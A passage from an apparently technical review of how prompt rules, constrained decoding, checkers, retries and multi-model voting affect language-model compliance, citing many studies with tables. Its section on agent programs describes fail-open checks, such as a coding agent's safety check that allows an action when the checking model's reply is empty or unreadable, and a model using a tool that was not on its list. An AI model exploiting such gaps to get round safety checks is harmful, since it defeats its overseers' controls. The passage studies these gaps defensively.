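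The pattern of errors with longer lists also fits this explanation. In Kutomanov's account of the study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, models given many rules failed mostly by leaving out required words. With 150 to 200 rules, they broke rules near the end of the list noticeably more often than rules near the beginning. With still longer lists, the errors were spread evenly.

Compliance also depends on how far a rule is from the point where it applies. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test in which users added formatting requirements over the course of a conversation. Average compliance fell from 81 percent at the first turn to 64 percent at the twentieth. Repeating all requirements at the end raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points, which suggests that many failures occurred because the requirements were scattered through earlier messages. Repetition would not resolve a contradiction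 between two rules.

Attaching each rule to a particular part of the output may also help. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, asked for documents in which up to 80 constraints each applied to a single section. For short documents, GPT-5.5's average score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 as the number of constraints rose from the lowest level to the highest. When the constraints applied to the whole text, its average was 0.71, even though there were far fewer of them. (A model judged some of the constraints, and its agreement with human judges was imperfect.)

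Constraints on other sections still had a small effect. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on one section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. With each step up in constraints elsewhere, the score on that section fell by about 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and by 5.5 percent for GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model. The drop looks more like a loss of attention than a conflict, since constraints on one section rarely contradict those on another.

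Changing how a prompt presents its rules has helped little. Eliav compared headings and bullet points, plain text, prose and tables, and found that none was consistently better. Moving the rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message helped two of the five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the other. In Vasileva's experiments, asking models to plan first did not help, and having them correct their own answers or giving them five attempts let them handle only one or two more rules.

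### When another rule costs more than it adds

Adding a rule to a prompt can lower overall compliance, even if the model follows it, by making the model less likely to follow the others. Suppose a model meets a requirement in 75 percent of answers when the prompt doesn't state it and in 95 percent when it does. Stating it then increases the average number of requirements met per answer by 0.2. But if the longer prompt also lowers compliance with every other rule by one percentage point, that average falls by 0.1 with ten other rules, 0.2 with 20 and 0.3 with 30. The addition therefore improves overall compliance only if there are fewer than 20 other rules, and reduces it if there are more. A developer might still add the rule to a longer list if it mattered more than the others.

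*What Prompts Don't Say* reports that leaving a requirement out of a prompt lowered compliance with it by 22.6 percent on average. But as prompts grew from 1 requirement to 19, compliance with the stated requirements fell by as much as 19 percent. Stating only selected requirements, and omitting those the model already met, worked better than stating them all and could shorten prompts by 43 percent.

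Leaving a requirement out of the prompt is risky when the developer switches to a new version of the model. Over several updates to GPT-4o and Llama, compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, one update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to write easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for that.

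## How far can enforced checks go?

Enforced checks can eliminate errors of form, such as a missing field or a number stored as text. They reduce errors of meaning only as far as a checker can recognize a wrong answer, and more retries don't raise that limit. A second model used as a checker or backup helps less than it would if the models failed independently, because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

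### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing. For each token:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability, as usual.
2. Software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, given the text so far.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

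When a program needs a price as a number, a model may write "4.98" in quotation marks, which makes it text. Constrained decoding blocks the quotation mark, so the model has to start with a digit. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave small models a receipt to convert into data. Two of them made this quotation-mark error, and constrained decoding raised the accuracy of both from 0 to 100 percent.

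The rules usually come from a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value each one takes. Enforcing a schema adds little time. In Chavan's tests, one popular tool prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4 percent.

Computer code is harder to check because a program can follow the grammar of its language and still break its type rules, for example by dividing a name by a number. The compiler, which checks and translates a program before it runs, rejects such programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, cite an estimate that type errors cause about 94 percent of compilation errors in model-written code in the programming language TypeScript, and grammar errors about 6 percent. To prevent type errors, the software has to work out after each token whether any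 continuation would give a program that follows the type rules.

### Valid but wrong

Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a business card or filling in a request to another program. The table shows the share of outputs that followed the schema and a score for their content, both in percent:

| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Content, unconstrained | Content, constrained |
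|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 92.9 | 100 | 87.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 78.6 | 100 | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.6 | 100 | 77.7 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 92.9 | 100 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With constraints, every model produces only valid output. Content scores rise too, partly because a price in the wrong format had counted as a wrong price. The remaining errors are ones the schema allows. One task called for a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema allowed a single request. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model requested both but filled the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That output still received full marks, so the scores in the last column are somewhat too high.

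On harder material, the gap between form and meaning is much wider. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, followed the schema 99.3 percent of the time, but it got only 79.8 percent of individual values right, and only 46.9 percent of its answers were entirely correct. The scoring is strict ("United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American"), and most models ran with reasoning switched off. Still, a schema check would have caught only about 1 in 75 of GPT-5.4's imperfect answers.

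Enforcing an output format adds nothing once a model follows the format by itself. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models called the right software tool with the right inputs. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already produced valid calls every time, and constrained decoding changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

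Enforcing a constraint can make a model's output worse, because blocking a token forces the model away from what it would otherwise have written. Studies disagree about how often this happens, and it seems to depend mainly on what the constraint blocks and when it applies.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that enforcing a schema lowered accuracy in models of up to 3 billion parameters. In the main test, three models attempted short puzzles with and without a strict schema that allowed only the answer. The schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. However, many of the right answers in the unconstrained outputs were in a form that a program could not use. The share of answers that were both right and usable fell by one percentage point, from 12.0 to 11.0 percent.

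In a second test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters turned requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcing the schema cut the share of correct entries from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. Almost all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept. An error this specific may come from a quirk of one model and schema, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to other systems.

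Constrained decoding helped in other experiments. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on a puzzle about the last letters of words, and the constraints raised their accuracy or left it unchanged. The largest, a Qwen model, went from 69 to 81 percent when it had to answer in JSON. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) had models choose from long fixed lists, such as the possible topics of a bank customer's question. Constrained decoding was the most accurate method in 21 of 24 settings and was 1 to 5 points behind in the other three.

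The constraint also made reasoning worthwhile on that task. Without constraints, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got 48.8 percent of the banking questions right when it answered directly and only 37.6 percent when it reasoned first, because the longer replies were harder for software to match to a label on the list. When the constraint applied to the final choice, reasoning first gave that model its best results. Ray likewise recommends letting a model reason freely and constraining only the final output. But Ray's calendar test is weak evidence for this advice, because it only reformatted the unconstrained answers and so could not have shown a loss.

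Two studies of the same method for generating program code seem to contradict each other. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reported that enforcing TypeScript's type rules cut compilation errors by more than half and slightly raised the share of programs that passed their tests. Biagiola and colleagues tested the same six models and found that the constrained programs passed significantly fewer tests in 22 of 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, with no clear difference in the other two. For Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the pass rate on one benchmark fell from 82.3 to 72.3 percent.

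In the 2025 paper, the model first wrote each program freely, and the software imposed the type rules only on a second attempt, if the first program did not compile. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, which did harm because the software supports only part of TypeScript and blocks valid code that uses the rest. In their test, it rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that one model had written and the real compiler had accepted.

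In one example, a model's unconstrained program calls a function, isPalindrome, and defines it further down, which TypeScript permits but the software enforcing the constraints does not. Under constraints, after writing "is", the model could only complete the name of an existing function. It produced isNaN, which tests whether something is not a number, so the program compiled but did the wrong thing. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time. Training Qwen2.5 to write code that the software accepts recovered about half of its loss on that benchmark.

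Even a trivial gap in the rules can be very damaging. Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a configuration file format simple enough to have a complete grammar. With the complete grammar, no model did worse, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model produced exactly the right file 48.1 percent of the time, up from 31.3 percent. When they then forbade the optional space before an equals sign, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 62.5 percent to 1.9 percent, mostly because it ran out of time.

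Type constraints are therefore safer when used only after an unconstrained attempt has failed, but they still aren't very effective. For the smallest model in the 2025 paper, the number of programs that did not compile fell from 103 to 44 out of 636, but the pass rates imply that only about 7 more programs passed their tests. For DeepSeek Coder, a larger model, 21 more programs compiled and about 14 more passed.

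### The limit of checking and retrying

Catching errors of meaning requires a checker that examines the answer itself, such as a test suite. The simplest way to use one is to reject answers that fail and have the model try again.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p. The checker accepts all right answers and a share f of wrong ones, so its coverage, the share of wrong answers it catches, is 1 − f. Each attempt then has three possible results:

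- The answer is right and the checker accepts it, with probability p.
- The answer is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The answer is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), so the model tries again.

The failure rate among accepted answers is the second probability divided by the sum of the first two:

failure rate = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

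If the model is right 80 percent of the time and the checker accepts a tenth of wrong answers, this is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4 percent. The table shows what retries do:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a right answer | Tasks with a wrong answer accepted | Tasks with no answer | Failure rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
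| 3 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| No limit | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 2.4% |

Retries let the system finish more tasks, but the failure rate among accepted answers stays at 2.4 percent because every attempt carries the same risk. Halving the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts lowers that rate to 1.2 percent, and halving the model's own failure rate instead lowers it to 1.1 percent.

A checker also can't catch errors that its contract doesn't cover. Suppose 30 percent of wrong answers break no stated rule. Even if the checker catches every violation, f is 0.3 and the failure rate among accepted answers is 7.0 percent. If it misses a tenth of the violations, f is 0.37 and the failure rate is 8.5 percent. How much checking can reduce failures therefore depends on how complete the specification is, whether a person or a model wrote it.

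The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the model, which makes retries look better than they are. Suppose instead that the model always solves 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the other 20 percent. With one attempt per task, the results match the first row of the table. But on a task the model can't solve, each retry gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. After ten attempts, it will have accepted one on 65 percent of those tasks, or 13 percent of all tasks. With no limit on attempts, the failure rate returns to 20 percent, the same as without a checker.

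This second case matters more as models improve, because the best models now fail mostly on prompts they get wrong nearly every time. For these models, it is better to stop after a few attempts and report that the task is unfinished.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests in two coding benchmarks. No number of retries would therefore let a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. They also found that if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts can be very low.

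Compilers are common checkers, but they can miss most wrong programs, as data from Biagiola and colleagues show. Without constraints, 98.1 percent of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's programs compiled and only 82.3 percent passed their tests, so the compiler caught about 11 percent of the wrong programs. By the formula, rerunning the model until a program compiled would raise the pass rate only to about 84 percent.

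### Real programs mostly check form

Weng and colleagues found that few model calls in agent programs satisfied their full contract. The programs did not fully enforce 63 percent of the individual conditions that the contracts required, or 72 percent of the conditions on the model's reply. Yet 97 percent of the conditions that programs did place on replies were in code. These checks mostly tested whether a reply was readable and less often whether it was acceptable. Many worked only for certain values or in certain parts of the program.

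STORM, a research assistant, prompts a model to assess whether a user's topic is appropriate and reply "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to assess whether an action complies with a policy. If the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable, the program allows the action.

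These gaps matter because 48 percent of model outputs in the sample decided what the program did next or ran as code, and 73 percent of those never reached a person. Weng and colleagues found 60 ways a missing check could let a bad output do harm, and triggered 38 of them. Some required no attacker. For example, a program called JARVIS prompted a model to pick a tool from an empty list. In all five runs, the model named a tool that wasn't on the list but existed elsewhere, and the program used it.

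Small changes to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases but fully closed the gap in only 23. Of the other 15, some required a judgment about meaning that a fixed rule can't make, and others needed better isolation from the rest of the computer. The researchers excluded gaps that would cause only a failed run or a poor result, so these tests cover security and don't measure the rate of ordinary wrong answers.

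### When the second model fails too

When no program can judge meaning, developers often add more models to check the first one's work or to vote on the answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that if five models each make an error 5 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 0.11 percent of the time. With up to 13 models, they report 3.4 errors per million, which is a well-known target in manufacturing.

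The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. Suppose instead that each model fails on 5 percent of tasks, with every model giving the same wrong answer on 2 percent and the other 3 percentage points of error being independent. A vote among five models then removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the failure rate falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent. Adding more models of the same kind can't bring it below 2 percent.

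Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often failures coincide. They ran 18,000 simulated retail and finance jobs, such as applying a refund policy, through pairs of agents in which the first handed its work to the second. Ordinary code scored both agents. The first always used Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, and the second used one of three models. The table gives percentages of jobs, except in the last column:

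| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Share of the first's failures on which the second succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 14.6 | 8.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same developer) | 39.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 19.9 | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B (other developer) | 37.9 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 14.0 | 12.7% |

Two copies of the same model failed together about two and a half times as often as independent agents would. Using Gemma, a different model with a similar failure rate, as the second agent helped only a little. Gemma succeeded on 13 percent of the jobs the first agent failed, compared with 8 percent for a second copy and the 63 percent expected if failures were independent.

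Ministral looks like the worst backup mainly because it fails more often overall. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used a measure of association that allows for differences in failure rate, both alternative models were significantly less correlated with the first agent than a second copy was. Choosing a model from a different developer made no consistent further difference, though they tested only one model of each kind.

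The handoff explains some of the overlap, since a bad result from the first agent can make the second one fail, but it can't explain all of it. In another setup, two copies of Mistral Small worked on the same jobs without seeing each other's output, and both failed in about 84 percent of the cases where at least one did. The difficulty of the jobs probably matters too. Some may be too hard for any model of this size, so even two unrelated models would both fail on them.

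All of these models are small. Stronger ones would fail less often, but their remaining failures may still coincide. With xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second, Grok failed on only 33 of 1,901 jobs. Mistral Small failed on all 33, compared with the two expected if their failures were independent. This was again a handoff, so Grok's errors may have caused some of Mistral Small's.

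Correlated failures are harmful when one agent is supposed to catch or replace the other's mistakes, but useful when a job requires both agents to succeed, because the failures overlap and spoil fewer jobs. The two copies of Mistral Small both succeeded on 59.7 percent of the jobs, compared with the 38.1 percent expected from multiplying their success rates.

Developers therefore have to measure how agents fail together. If each of four agents succeeds 75 percent of the time and nothing else is known, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 75 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrowed the range with data from four copies of Mistral Small. All four succeeded on the same job in 53.3 percent of 717 jobs. Using only how often each copy and each pair succeeded, the researchers could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate for all four was at least 24.6 percent. Adding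 the results for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2 percent.

### Finding the next kind of failure

Developers usually write a check for a kind of failure that someone has already noticed. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that new kinds become exponentially harder to find. They assume that the number of failure types discovered after T observed failures grows no faster than the logarithm of T:

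types found ≤ A + σ ln T

A and σ are constants for a particular area of use. Rearranging the formula shows that finding q types takes at least e^((q − A)/σ) observed failures. Arbuzov and colleagues use 1.85 for σ. If discovery is as fast as the formula allows, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and ten more about 220 times as many.

Arbuzov and colleagues present the logarithm as an assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. The value of σ comes from three existing catalogues of errors, which have roughly 8 to 20 categories each. Each catalogue provides one total, which depends on how finely its compilers divided the errors, and no record of how quickly new types appeared. They also mention an alternative, a power law that describes how new words appear as a text gets longer. Under that law, going from 17 types to 22 would take 1.5 to 1.9 times as many failures,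 compared with 15 times as many under the logarithm.

They also prove that no finite set of fixes can cover every type of failure if new types never stop appearing. They acknowledge that this result concerns the worst case, not the average failure rate. The remaining types may be so rare that together they hardly matter, much like the infinite list of questions in the proofs about hallucination.

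They are more hopeful about narrow domains. If a system has fixed tasks, data formats, tools and standards, such as one that reviews a single kind of contract, they expect a limited list of failure types, with a few causing most of the failures. As a rule of thumb for planning, they suggest that about 50 fixes would cover most failures in many domains.

Returns still diminish within a narrow domain. By their approximation, if there are 17 types of failure and each fix eliminates one, it takes 5 fixes to remove half the failures, 13 to remove 90 percent and all 17 to remove 99 percent. The actual number of fixes could be smaller, because one tool can fix several types. For example, letting a model run Python code prevents mistakes in arithmetic, counting and dates. In one experiment they cite, this raised accuracy on a hard set of mathematics problems from 20.1 to 61.5 percent, and most of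 the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the question.

Some of the evidence for short lists is weaker than it looks. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which two error types accounted for 86 percent of failures on HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark. One is AssertionError, which Python reports when a program's output fails a test. This category covers almost every way of computing a wrong answer, so no single fix would remove it.

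The approach is also untested on agents that carry out long tasks. Even in a narrow domain, a new tool, document type or policy can introduce failures that existing checks don't cover.

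## Do stronger models gain less from constraints?

Stronger models usually gain fewer percentage points from constraints because they have fewer failures left to remove. Whether they also gain less in proportion depends on the constraint. In the few experiments that vary both the model and the constraint, some constraints remove as large a share of a strong model's failures as of a weak model's, while others do more harm than good once the model is strong enough.

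### The same failures or different ones?

If a larger model and a constraint remove the same failures, they are what economists call substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful. If they remove different failures, each still helps when the other is present.

Suppose a small model fails on 20 percent of tasks and a large one on 4 percent. A constraint that halves both rates saves 10 percentage points with the small model and 2 with the large one. The benefit shrinks in points but not in proportion. The constraint might also lower the large model's failure rate only to 3.8 percent, or all the way to 1 percent. The table splits the failures into those the constraint removes and those it leaves, assuming that it causes no new ones:

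| | Points the constraint removes | Points it leaves | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 20% → 10% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Large model, 4% → 2% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Large model, 4% → 3.8% | 0.2 | 3.8 | 5% |
| Large model, 4% → 1% | 3 | 1 | 75% |

If the rate falls to 2 percent, the larger size has removed four fifths of both kinds of failure, so the constraint removes the same share of failures from both models. If the rate falls only to 3.8 percent, the large model already avoids 98 percent of the failures that the constraint would have removed from the small one. The two are close substitutes, and a developer who has paid for the large model gains little by adding the constraint. If the rate falls to 1 percent, the larger size has mostly removed failures that the constraint can't prevent. The constraint removes three quarters of the remaining failures, so the two are complements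 in proportional terms.

The same is true in the other direction. Switching to the large model removes 80 percent of failures without the constraint. With the constraint in place, it removes 80 percent in the case that ends at a 2 percent failure rate, 62 percent in the case that ends at 3.8 percent, and 90 percent in the case that ends at 1 percent.

Even in that last case, the constraint lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points with the small model and only 3 with the large one. If a study reports only percentage-point changes, almost any constraint will therefore look like a substitute for a better model.

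### Larger models and type rules

Type rules for program code provide a real example. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, which imposed type rules only when a first attempt did not compile, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on 636 programs each. The table shows how many programs did not compile, and what share of all programs failed their tests, before and after:

| Parameters | Did not compile | Proportion removed | Failed their tests | Proportion removed |
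|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 103 → 44 | 57% | 70.9% → 69.8% | 1.6% |
| 9 billion | 45 → 13 | 71% | 43.4% → 41.7% | 3.9% |
| 27 billion | 15 → 2 | 87% | 30.5% → 28.8% | 5.6% |

The constraint prevented fewer compilation errors in the larger models, but a larger share of the errors those models made. On the tests, the larger models gained at least as many percentage points as the smallest one, though these gains are only about 7, 11 and 11 programs, too few to establish a trend. On another set of problems, the constraint removed a similar share of each model's compilation errors (60, 67 and 65 percent). Neither set of results suggests that larger models gain proportionally less.

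However, some of the larger models' advantage may come from the second attempt included in the constrained condition. A stronger model is more likely to succeed on a second attempt even without type rules, and the study did not include an unconstrained second attempt for comparison.

### Models that already obey the rule

A proof in *Constrained Decoding* shows why a constraint sometimes does nothing for a strong model. Suppose that, for a given prompt and line of reasoning, a model would give the right answer with probability p. At each token of that answer, some share of the model's probability is on tokens that the constraint permits. Multiplying these shares together gives a number Z, which is at most 1. Blocking the forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest changes the probability of the right answer to:

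p / Z

If p is 0.60 and Z is 0.75, the constraint raises the chance of success to 0.80 and halves the failures. A stronger model might have a p of 0.90 and nearly always follow the rule without the constraint, so that Z is 0.99. Its chance of success then rises only to 0.91. But if its Z is 0.92 instead, the chance rises to 0.98 and nearly four fifths of its failures disappear. The benefit therefore depends on how many of the remaining failures break the rule, which can be many or few in a strong model.

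The paper's own results fit this only loosely. Qwen3.5 models attempted puzzles that required joining the last letters of four names, and a separate 32-billion-parameter Qwen model extracted the answers from their reasoning. Forcing the extracted answer to have exactly four letters cut the failure rate from 37.1 to 31.3 percent for the 2-billion-parameter solver, from 15.9 to 13.1 percent for the 4-billion one and from 13.2 to 10.1 percent for the 9-billion one. These are relative reductions of 16, 18 and 23 percent. The constraint always acted on the same extracting model, so this is weak evidence about how model size changes a constraint's effect.

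### Constraints that block good answers

The proof also assumes that the constraint permits the right answer. When it doesn't, a stronger model can lose more than a weaker one. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026), in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, had four Qwen2.5 models turn 1,034 questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The table gives the share of queries that returned the right result, with and without an enforced grammar:

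| Parameters | Without grammar | With grammar | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.5% | 13.9% | +0.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 35.1% | +2.5 |
| 3 billion | 47.7% | 44.5% | −3.2 |
| 7 billion | 64.3% | 60.0% | −4.3 |

The grammar was incomplete, so it blocked some correct queries. For example, it could not express the condition "IS NOT NULL", which selects rows where a value is present. The grammar corrected 25 queries and broke 58 with the 3-billion-parameter model, and corrected 28 and broke 73 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

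The larger model lost more from the grammar because it had more correct queries to break. The grammar broke nearly the same share of correct queries for both models, 12 percent for the smaller and 11 percent for the larger, and the share of wrong queries it fixed rose from about 5 percent for the smaller model to 8 percent for the larger. The grammar also reduced the benefit of scale. Moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters removed 47 percent of failures without the grammar and 38 percent with it.

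Even a much better constraint eventually has this problem. Suppose it removes half of all failures but spoils 1 percent of good outputs. It lowers a failure rate of 20 percent to 10.8 percent and a rate of 4 percent to about 3 percent, but raises a rate of 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. The constraint stops helping once the model fails on fewer than about 2 percent of tasks, and even with a perfect model, the system would still fail 1 percent of the time. To keep helping, a constraint therefore has to become more accurate as the model improves. A checker that wrongly rejects a good answer does less damage if the model can try again.

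*Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression (2026)* also found that enforced grammars help smaller models most, and suggests constraining a small model as a cheaper alternative to a larger one. But it also found larger gains with unfamiliar languages. A strong model may break the rules of a language it has rarely seen, so familiarity with the format may matter as much as model size.

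### Simple and complicated output formats

In two studies from July 2026, Jean-Jacques Dubray varies a written requirement instead of an enforced one. Models read a system's source code and write a specification of how each action changes the system's state. Dubray then replays steps recorded from the system and checks whether the specification gives the same results.

Dubray calls the required form of the specification a contract, a narrower sense of the word than Meyer's. The minimal contract asks for one function that takes the current state and an action and returns the new state. The heavy contract asks for a program built with a library for SAM, a way of structuring software that Dubray devised. It has more parts to connect and more information to keep track of. (Dubray also tested a contract in TLA+, a formal specification language.)

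In Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, four Claude models described a spinlock, which stops two threads of a program from using the same resource at once. Each model wrote five specifications per condition, and Dubray tested them on 28 recorded steps. With the minimal contract, every specification from every model was right on every step. With the heavy contract, results depended on the model and on whether the prompt also explained the lock's rules:

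| Model | Heavy contract | Heavy contract, rules explained | Proportion of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.9% | 95.7% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 89.3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.6% | 40.7% | 17% |

Explaining the rules helped Haiku, the weakest model, the least proportionally. Even with the explanation, Haiku scored not far above 21.4 percent, the score for a specification that never changes anything, because six of the 28 steps leave the lock as it was. The five specifications in each condition usually behaved in only one or two distinct ways, so they provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

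Every model scored perfectly on the lock with the minimal contract, so the test couldn't show whether model strength still matters when the format is simple. The lock has only three observable states, and its behaviour is easy to guess from the names of the actions. Dubray then gave the same models the same minimal contract for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several computers consistent, and none of the 20 specifications passed every test. The perfect scores therefore depended on the lock being easy.

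### A payment system

The other study, Dubray (2026), *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, used the software that handles card payments in a restaurant. It added three models from the French company Mistral. Each of the seven models wrote five specifications per contract, and Dubray tested them on 101 recorded steps. The table gives the average share of steps that the specifications got right:

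| Model | Heavy contract | Minimal contract |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 95.8% |
| Mistral Large | 79.6% | 97.0% |
| Devstral | 58.2% | 92.7% |
| Leanstral | 64.6% | 87.7% |

With the minimal contract, the Claude models scored between 95.8 and 100 percent, and the Mistral models between 87.7 and 97.0. Switching from the heavy contract to the minimal one raised the scores of the three strongest Claude models by at most 1.2 points, and those of the other four models by between 17 and 96. The proportion of failures removed did not follow the same pattern. The switch removed half of Sonnet's failures, 65 percent of Leanstral's, 96 percent of Haiku's and all of Opus's. The proportions for Opus and Sonnet are based on only six failures each out of 505.

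Haiku scored zero because it made the same mistake in all five specifications. It copied the way the restaurant's code connected its actions instead of following the library's instructions, so none of the actions ran, though the logic inside them was mostly right. An automatic test of a single action would have caught this, so a simple enforced check might have recovered much of the score lost under the heavy written contract. The comparison doesn't measure how much constraints help overall, because no condition let the models choose their own format.

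Dubray owns the restaurant, built its payment software and invented SAM, so the poor results for SAM go against his interest, which makes them more credible. Claude models wrote the payment code and the reference specifications, and Dubray acknowledges that familiarity with the code may partly explain Claude's lead over Mistral. The recorded steps came from the project's own simulation of the payment service, which differed from the company's real test service in at least one response.

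### Using a checker's feedback

Dubray's work on Raft also suggests that strong models can gain more from a checker than weak models do. After the first attempt, each model received its own specification, the steps it got wrong along with the correct results, and any safety rules it had broken. It then had one chance to rewrite the specification.

Four of Fable's five specifications and two of Opus's then passed every test, but none of Sonnet's or Haiku's did. Three of Sonnet's became much worse, with one falling from 95 correct steps out of 97 to 59. All five of Haiku's ended at 93 and failed the same four steps. On the spinlock with the heavy contract, Haiku made no progress after three rounds of feedback, while Fable went from 14 correct steps to all 28 in one round.

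In these tests, stronger models gained more from the checker because they could work out a correction from the same kind of feedback. Part of the difference on Raft comes from the starting point, though, since four of Fable's five specifications already reproduced every recorded step and failed only on a safety rule.

### Contracts attached to data

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of contract across many more models. An "observation contract" is a piece of data that an agent receives from a tool and can use later only under certain conditions. The agent satisfies the contract if it uses the data before the deadline and the data passes an integrity check. For example, a temporary download link works only until it expires and only if every character is unchanged.

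The benchmark has 33 tasks. Some mainly test timing, such as waiting before retrying a busy service, and others mainly test exact copying. Most test both, through logins, signed requests, shared resources or work that involves several services. Each of 38 model variants attempted every task three times. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0% |
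| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion (17 billion used per token) | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% |

The smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, could call tools but gave up after one or two failed attempts, before any contract came into play. The jump between it and the next-smallest model therefore does not show that the larger one learned to respect contracts. The failure rate fell by 18 percent from 9 to 27 billion parameters, and by another 17 percent of what remained at 397 billion. Other families did not show the same jump. Qwen2.5 models stayed at zero up to 32 billion parameters and reached 23 percent at 72 billion, so the training method matters as well as size.

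All 14 models for which Wang and colleagues give detailed results failed the same four tasks. One requires the agent to reproduce a link of 8,192 characters from earlier in the conversation. The others involve a lock shared between computers, a security certificate and a log of events. These four make up 12 percent of the benchmark, so a model that fails them can't score above 88 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 failed these four tasks and three others in all three attempts, which accounts for 21 of its 22 failures. Each of those three other tasks was solved by at least one other model.

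This does not prove that failures have a floor, because every task has a reference program that solves it and the models are older than the leading models of late 2026. However, the people who wrote the reference programs knew how the hidden checker worked, so unclear instructions could explain why every model failed some of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues suggest letting software store long links and giving the model only a short name for each. The model would then have no long text to copy, so this kind of failure would largely disappear in small and large models alike. They did not measure how much this would help each model. In their only experiment with added help, GPT-5.1 retried 42 failed attempts and succeeded 6 times with no hint and 8 times with a hint that named the kind of mistake it had made. The benchmark otherwise varies the model and not the constraint, so it can't show whether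 stronger models gain less from constraints.

### Strength as a stand-in for size

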